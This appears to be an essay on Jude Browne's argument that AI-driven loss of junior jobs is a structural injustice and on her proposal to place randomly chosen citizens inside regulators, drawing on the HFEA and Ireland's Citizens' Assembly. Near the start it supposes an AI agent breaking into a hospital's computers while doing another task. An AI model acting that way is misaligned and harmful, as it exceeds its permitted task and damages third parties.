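In the United States, Congress is considering three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law (*The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer, December 2026). One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers while doing something else, the developer might have to pay. This would not help the 22-year-old, because the models that took over junior work did what their users wanted. The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which might help her and would not require anyone to prove fault.

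### Britain's "pro-innovation" approach and voluntary codes

In the book's *Introduction*, Browne (2025) says she wants to move beyond the legal devices for finding developers and users at fault. Her main example is Britain, where the government set out a "pro-innovation" approach in a March 2023 white paper. It gave existing regulators five principles, including fairness and transparency, to apply in their own fields, and put off legislation. Browne argues that this approach fails to address the structural injustices inherent in the growing use of AI. Part of the difficulty is that no regulator is responsible for the supply of first jobs, although one concerned with equality can investigate a biased recruitment tool.

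Her chapter also covers voluntary codes of ethics, including one that a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018. One of the committee's principles was that all citizens should have the right to an education that enables them to flourish alongside AI. Such an education would help people like the 22-year-old, but no company could provide it alone and the code did not oblige anyone to. Companies could do more to follow another principle, that AI should be intelligible and fair, but they could ignore it without penalty. A voluntary code is therefore weaker than liability when someone is at fault, and it does little when nobody is.

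British policy has moved only slightly since the white paper. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to legislate on the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave organisations more freedom to fully automate important decisions about people, as long as those people can contest a decision and ask for a human to intervene. These rights help an applicant whom a tool has rejected, but not someone who was never shown an advert for the job, because they have no decision to contest.

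AI companies have since suggested more ambitious forms of self-regulation. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web (November 2026) reported this in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Browne is not known to have commented on the proposal.

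Such an agreement is more demanding than a list of principles, since a laboratory could clearly fail to comply. But the laboratories would have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Even a good measure would do little about the structural problem. A model can replace a junior programmer without being cleverer than people, and the agreement would give graduates no say in where the limits are set.

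### Can law reduce structural injustice?

Courts assign liability, but parliaments can also change the rules under which everyone acts. The labour lawyer Virginia Mantouvalou makes this point in *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Her example is Toni, an agency care worker in Britain who has irregular hours and no pay for travelling between clients. Toni leaves to look for something more stable and claims benefits. To keep them, she has to apply for all suitable jobs, including agency work, so she ends up back where she started. Identifiable legal rules have trapped her, even though no employer has broken the law.

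Mantouvalou calls this state-mediated structural injustice, and suspects that Sandy's story would look similar if Young had said more about housing and welfare law. She accepts that legal change will not address every structural injustice. *Structural Injustice and the Law*, the collection she edited with Wolff (2024), similarly claims that legal reform can reduce or even eliminate some forms of structural injustice. Browne contributed a chapter on regulators.

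This objection is less serious because Browne doesn't think law is useless against structural injustice. In *Putting the Public into the Public Body*, Browne (2025) calls tracing liability "not useful", but elsewhere she allows for legal duties that bind people who are not at fault. Mantouvalou's example poses more of a problem for the idea that structural injustice is untraceable. If a parliament can foresee what its benefit rules will do to people like Toni, it seems reasonable to hold the state responsible for the result. Mantouvalou wants courts to do so under human rights law, although assigning this responsibility is "no easy task", according to a 2023 review of her book *Structural Injustice and Workers' Rights*.

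The objection has less force for entry-level jobs. No existing law contributes as obviously to the loss of the job itself, though benefit rules could make unemployment worse for a 22-year-old programmer by pushing her into insecure work, as they did Toni. A government could subsidise training or first jobs, and if it foresaw the problem and did nothing, McKeown would call the injustice avoidable. Those are reasons for political action, but they give the programmer a weak case in court.

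### The few firms that make the models

Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, whereas thousands of landlords and tenants shape a housing market. If AI is destroying junior jobs, it is fairly obvious whose products are involved. The philosophers Christian Barry and Kate Macdonald, whom Browne answers in the chapter on untraceability, would not require proof that any one company's contribution was necessary. They imagine ten people pushing a rock down a hill on to a car, when any five could have done it, and point out that all ten can be liable. They add that people can be liable for harm they didn't intend, if they could reasonably have foreseen it and could have avoided it without great sacrifice. AI companies would find it hard to claim that they could not have foreseen job losses, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could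 eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

Browne agrees that all ten people are liable for the car. She answers that pushing a rock at a car is a wrongful act, not part of the ordinary pursuit of private interests. By the same reasoning, a company that sells software to make programmers more productive has done nothing wrong, even if it knows that its customers will hire fewer programmers. This is a good reply, but it relies more on the lawfulness of the sale than on untraceability. Anyone can find the companies, but they have broken no rule, and nobody can connect a particular model to a particular graduate's lack of a job.

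A government could act without solving either problem. For example, it could charge AI companies a levy in proportion to their revenue and spend the money on training and first jobs. This would be a legal duty of the kind Browne allows, and it would not require a finding of fault. The levy would be easier to collect from a few large firms than from everyone who affects the price of a flat. But someone would have to decide how large it should be and who should benefit, while economists still disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated.

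## Her proposal to put lay citizens inside regulators

Browne begins her Cambridge course, *AI, Structural Injustice & Political Responsibility*, with a passage from a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. According to Yudkowsky, many AI researchers expect a catastrophe but keep working because others would continue without them. He calls this "a stupid state of affairs" and wants the rest of humanity to help the industry solve its collective action problem, in which each person has a sensible reason to continue but the group ends up with a result that few of them want.

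Unlike Sandy's neighbours, these researchers know what they are contributing to, but none of them can solve the problem by stopping alone either. In the same article, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on training the largest models. Browne is more interested in who should make decisions about technology, and she wants ordinary citizens to have a permanent part in them.

### Why Browne turns to the state

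The futurist Amy Webb told an interviewer that no "big switch" would fix the harm technology does, but that people could make a thousand small changes through their daily decisions. Browne thinks this is right but unworkable, because someone has to choose and coordinate the changes. For example, an employer that keeps a junior post out of conscience pays a salary that its competitors save. A subsidy or rule covering every employer would remove that disadvantage, and only a state can introduce one.

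Young doubted that states would do this, since they tend to depend on private interests. In her version of the theory, people exercise political responsibility through civil society. Browne (2025), in *Legal, Moral and Structural Actions, Injustices and Responsibilities*, argues that the state and legal institutions can exercise it too. She admires social movements but thinks they have little chance of changing millions of people's behaviour without the state's help. Britain already has the means, since its public bodies have some 300,000 staff and budgets of more than £220 billion.

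A national regulator can bind every firm in its own market but can't stop a laboratory abroad. Browne's approach therefore suits the loss of junior jobs in Britain better than the race Yudkowsky described, in which governments have a collective action problem of their own.

### Capture and the regulatory gift

Browne agrees with Young that states often serve industry, and she has studied how this happens. Most scholars explain it by regulatory capture, in which an industry turns its regulator away from the public interest. An industry can do this without bribes. Mervyn King, who ran the Bank of England during the 2008 financial crisis, said regulators struggled to cope with the amount of time, money and legal effort banks had used to argue that they complied with the rules. Regulators may also rely on companies to explain a technology to them, which is an obvious danger with AI.

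*The Regulatory Gift* (2020) describes a different process, in which a government openly reshapes regulation in favour of business, on its own initiative and across many industries. Ministers present the change as a cure for some failing, such as waste or unaccountable officials. They also give regulators new duties that gradually alter what those regulators are for. Business groups then praise the government, which helps it look competent with the economy.

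Her example is the British reform that began with the Public Bodies Act 2011. The country had about 900 regulatory public bodies, and politicians of all parties thought this was too many. By 2015 the government had abolished 290 and merged another 165 into fewer than 70. Ministers later told regulators to find £2 of savings for every £1 of new costs they imposed on business, and then raised the target to £3. The Deregulation Act 2015 also gave regulators a "growth duty" to consider whether their work promoted economic growth.

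Browne accepts that some of these changes served the public. She also concedes in a note that it may be hard to establish who intended what, and a government that seems to act unprompted may have listened to lobbyists for years. The distinction is still useful because the two problems need different remedies. Stricter rules on lobbying might prevent capture, but they would not stop a minister who cuts a regulator's powers openly and with voters' approval.

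### A lay-centred public body

Browne proposes changing the balance of private and public interests inside regulators. She calls for a "radical reshaping" of public bodies around lay governance, and acknowledges that no country has such a system.

The model combines a regulator with a mini-public. In her book, Browne discusses giving public bodies some of a mini-public's features, such as livestreamed proceedings, along with powers to regulate and to recommend policy. She connects their membership with plurality, Arendt's term for the fact that people differ and see the world they share from different positions. Since organisers usually choose a mini-public's members by lot, a lottery would be the natural way to fill the seats. Experts would still have a role, but not the central one.

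These bodies would practise what Browne calls structural speculation, which means thinking about how ordinary, untraceable actions may be contributing to an injustice. For example, they could ask who will be a senior programmer in fifteen years if firms stop training juniors now. They would not first have to find someone at fault, whereas a court would ask whether an employer had discriminated against the 22-year-old programmer.

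A government that adopted this outline would still have to decide how many citizens should sit on each body and for how long, who would set the agenda, and whether the citizens could outvote the experts. The last decision matters most, because a lay majority could refuse a company a licence, while advisory members would provide little more than a permanent consultation. Parliament would still control some matters in either case. For example, a lay body could recommend a levy on AI companies to pay for first jobs, but a regulator has no general power to tax.

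### The fertility regulator

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) is Browne's main example of a regulator that already includes lay people. After the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry. In 1984, her committee recommended an independent regulator with "substantial lay representation" and a lay chair. Parliament created the HFEA in 1990. By law, its chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those fields must be fewer than half of the other members.

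Browne wrote in 2020 that it was hard to imagine a better structure for serving the public interest in this field. The HFEA consulted experts and the public about mitochondrial donation, in which doctors move the nuclear DNA from a woman's egg or embryo into a donor's so that the child does not inherit a mitochondrial disease. It recommended allowing the technique under strict regulation, and Parliament did so in 2015. In 2016 the HFEA licensed the Francis Crick Institute to edit the genes of embryos for research. Browne uses these cases to argue that good regulation can help scientists, because the public trusts the limits on their work.

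But "lay" has a narrower meaning here than in a mini-public. Julia Chain, who became chair in 2021, had been managing partner of a leading law firm, according to the HFEA's *Meet our Authority members*. A profile by the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation, describes another lay member, who served from 2008 to 2015, as an experienced barrister specialising in regulation. Britain's regulators of health professionals have also moved towards what the Professional Standards Authority calls regulation shared between the professions and the public. They too appoint their lay members. The HFEA is good evidence that people without scientific training can govern a difficult science. But they often had long experience of committees and legal documents, so its record is weaker evidence of how citizens chosen by lot would do.

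The HFEA's design did not protect it from ministers either. The coalition government planned to abolish it under the Public Bodies Act and give its work to other regulators, and relented only after passionate debate in Parliament and among the public. The HFEA then had to justify its existence every three years. In 2015–16 it got 79 per cent of its income from the clinics and laboratories it regulated. It had 66 staff, a recruitment freeze and a deficit of about £885,000. It needed more money from clinics but also had to show that it was not a burden on them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics opposed applying the growth duty to the HFEA, arguing that a proportionate decision should not change just to suit the economy.

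Browne also thinks the HFEA's remit is too narrow, because it mainly covers liability. One of her examples is elective egg freezing, which companies such as Apple and Facebook have offered their staff. The HFEA can discipline a clinic that treats a patient badly. But if freezing becomes common, employers may come to expect women to postpone having children, even though no clinic has done anything wrong. Lay members cannot do much about this while the law confines them to supervising clinics and laboratories. A government that wanted Browne's kind of regulator would therefore have to widen the remit as well as change the membership.

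### The Irish Citizens' Assembly

Browne's other main example did use ordinary citizens. Since 1983 the Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution had severely restricted abortion. In 2016 Enda Kenny's government set up a Citizens' Assembly to consider the amendment, partly to appease public discontent, according to *Changed Utterly*. A polling company recruited 99 citizens to reflect the population by age, sex, class and region, and a Supreme Court judge chaired them. Over five weekends they heard evidence from experts and campaign groups. In April 2017, 64 per cent voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. In a referendum on 25 May 2018, 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the amendment.

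The similarity between those two figures doesn't prove that the assembly changed public opinion. David Farrell and colleagues found that most members favoured liberalisation from the start, though a fair number were undecided and the group became more liberal as it went on. The Living Library's *When Mini-Publics and Maxi-Publics Coincide* summarises their paper. The assembly may have mattered more because it showed nervous politicians how much liberalisation the public would accept. Activists had also campaigned for years and taken cases to international human rights bodies.

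The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Abortion and the Citizens' Assembly* (2018) reports that members chose from a list of familiar legal approaches, such as time limits and exceptions on medical grounds, and had little chance to devise anything new. It suggests they could usefully have spent several more meetings on how to put their decision into law. Having little chance to devise new policies would be a greater handicap with AI, since few countries have tried any policy for replacing lost junior jobs.

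Browne takes the assembly seriously as a place for speculative thinking, but considers mini-publics too limited to rely on alone. The Irish members could not make or enforce rules, and the assembly moved on to other topics after reporting on abortion. That was adequate for a constitutional question that a referendum could settle, but a body dealing with AI and employment would need to revisit its decisions as the evidence changed.

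A British citizens' jury on editing the genes of human embryos met for four days in September 2022 and made 15 recommendations. Most jurors supported the technology with conditions, but Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) records that a minority could not contemplate it while disabled people faced such inequality. This is the kind of structural concern that Browne wants regulators to consider. The jurors did not need to find anyone at fault to raise it, but they had no power to act on it, so it could be lost.

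### Experts, parliaments and advisers

Regulators need experts to judge whether a company's AI safety tests are any good, because an untrained person may not notice that a test is too easy. Moss (2025), in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy*, points out that politicians usually lack the knowledge to regulate technology well, and that a regulator's independence from them helps protect free speech. But Moss doubts that technical skill can make a regulator legitimate when people disagree about values. An economist can estimate how many junior jobs a levy would pay for, but that estimate doesn't settle whether those jobs matter more than cheaper software.

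Lay people could also learn more than critics expect. Browne discusses the economist Anthony Downs's idea of "rational ignorance", which is that most people have little reason to study policy because one vote hardly ever decides an election. A member of a small body has much more influence, and so a better reason to study. This is a good answer to the charge that citizens are too ignorant. But members would still depend on whoever taught them, and the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that made it. A lay body would therefore need its own technical staff, and the HFEA's finances show that ministers may not pay for enough of them.

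Companies could try to win over the lay members too. A lottery would make it difficult to plant a sympathetic person, and livestreaming would let outsiders watch the arguments. It is harder to decide how long members should serve, because six months may be barely enough to understand the subject, but over six years members may absorb the industry's outlook by working closely with its staff, a problem scholars call cultural capture.

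The case for elected politicians is that voters can remove them. A government that wins an election after promising to cut regulation has a mandate that no randomly chosen citizen can match, even if Browne would call its policy a regulatory gift. The political scientist Ian Shapiro, whose view of mini-publics Browne also considers, thinks democracy depends more on parties competing for power than on deliberation. He argues that wealthy people with strong views can exploit deliberation.

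Browne earlier answered the charge that regulators are undemocratic by arguing that election campaigns rarely cover the details of regulation and that politicians often know too little about them. Anthony Bertelli, a scholar of public administration, takes a similar view in an endorsement of Browne (2025), crediting her with showing that independence from politics can help regulators understand the public interest. But a politician's ignorance is at least as good a reason to appoint experts as to appoint citizens. Browne is more persuasive when she criticises ministers. The Public Bodies Act let them abolish organisations that Parliament had spent a long time designing, including the HFEA, whose legislation had taken more than 100 hours of debate. Yet the HFEA survived largely because of parliamentarians. Lay regulators would need allies in Parliament, and it would be reasonable to let Parliament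 overrule them by passing a law.

Other reformers would keep citizens as advisers. Georgetown Law (2025) recommends feeding structured public deliberation into regulators' decisions, with information flowing both ways. Escobar and Elstub (2026), in *Blueprints for Democratic Wellbeing*, want citizens to deliberate alongside Britain's four parliaments. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes limited tasks, such as reviewing whether an institution acted legitimately. These plans would be easier to introduce, and elected or appointed officials would still answer for the result. But those officials could ignore the advice, and Browne complains that they already listen too much to industry. *Developments in the Law*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, goes further and proposes giving every stakeholder a seat in governing AI. That would include the companies,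 so it might not shift the balance of interests as Browne wants.

Deliberation is also slow. The Irish members took about five months over one subject, which is long enough for an AI company to release a new model. A permanent body would save time on recruiting and briefing people, but it would still have to let its staff act alone in an emergency. Speed matters less for the problems that interest Browne most. For example, firms may gradually stop training juniors over several years, so a good decision that takes six months could still help.

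### Citizens' panels on AI

Some groups have already held public deliberations on AI, but gave citizens little power. During the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the non-profit Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI. Its 11 members attended public events around the summit and questioned specialists. Their recommendations included training for people whose work would change and a larger role for citizens in governing AI. The governments and companies at the summit did not have to respond to the recommendations.

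In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) objects that small groups inside companies write the rules for AI's behaviour in private, and suggests that users should help write them. Their input could improve a chatbot's rules on medical advice, for example, but a company is unlikely to ask its users whether it should sell software that replaces junior staff.

Some critics think such exercises can make matters worse. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, examine European Union mini-publics on virtual worlds and AI. Their title, adapted from "greenwashing", refers to the worry that officials can use a panel to make a policy look more democratic than it is. Deliberation may also displace other ways of challenging decisions. If a government ignores a panel of strangers, the panel has no organisation behind it to call a strike or go to court, as a trade union could. Cohen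 and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, likewise stress the public's ability to challenge decisions.

Browne's proposal is less open to the first criticism, because her lay members would belong to a body with real powers. The second applies more strongly, because a regulator that includes ordinary citizens could tell a union that the public already has a voice. To prevent this, a government could give outside groups the right to present evidence and appeal against decisions. Browne has her own reason to want these groups involved, since campaigners such as Thunberg first made people see climate change as an injustice.

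She may say more about this in *Lay Governance*. Her co-author, Phil Parvin, took part in a workshop on the subject that Browne co-hosted in April 2021. Parvin argued in 2018 that democracies should stop relying on mass participation, which is hardest for poorer citizens, and look for ways to treat people as equals even when most of them don't participate. A small body chosen by lot could do that if it paid its members properly. Otherwise Toni, the care worker with irregular hours, would probably have to turn down her seat.
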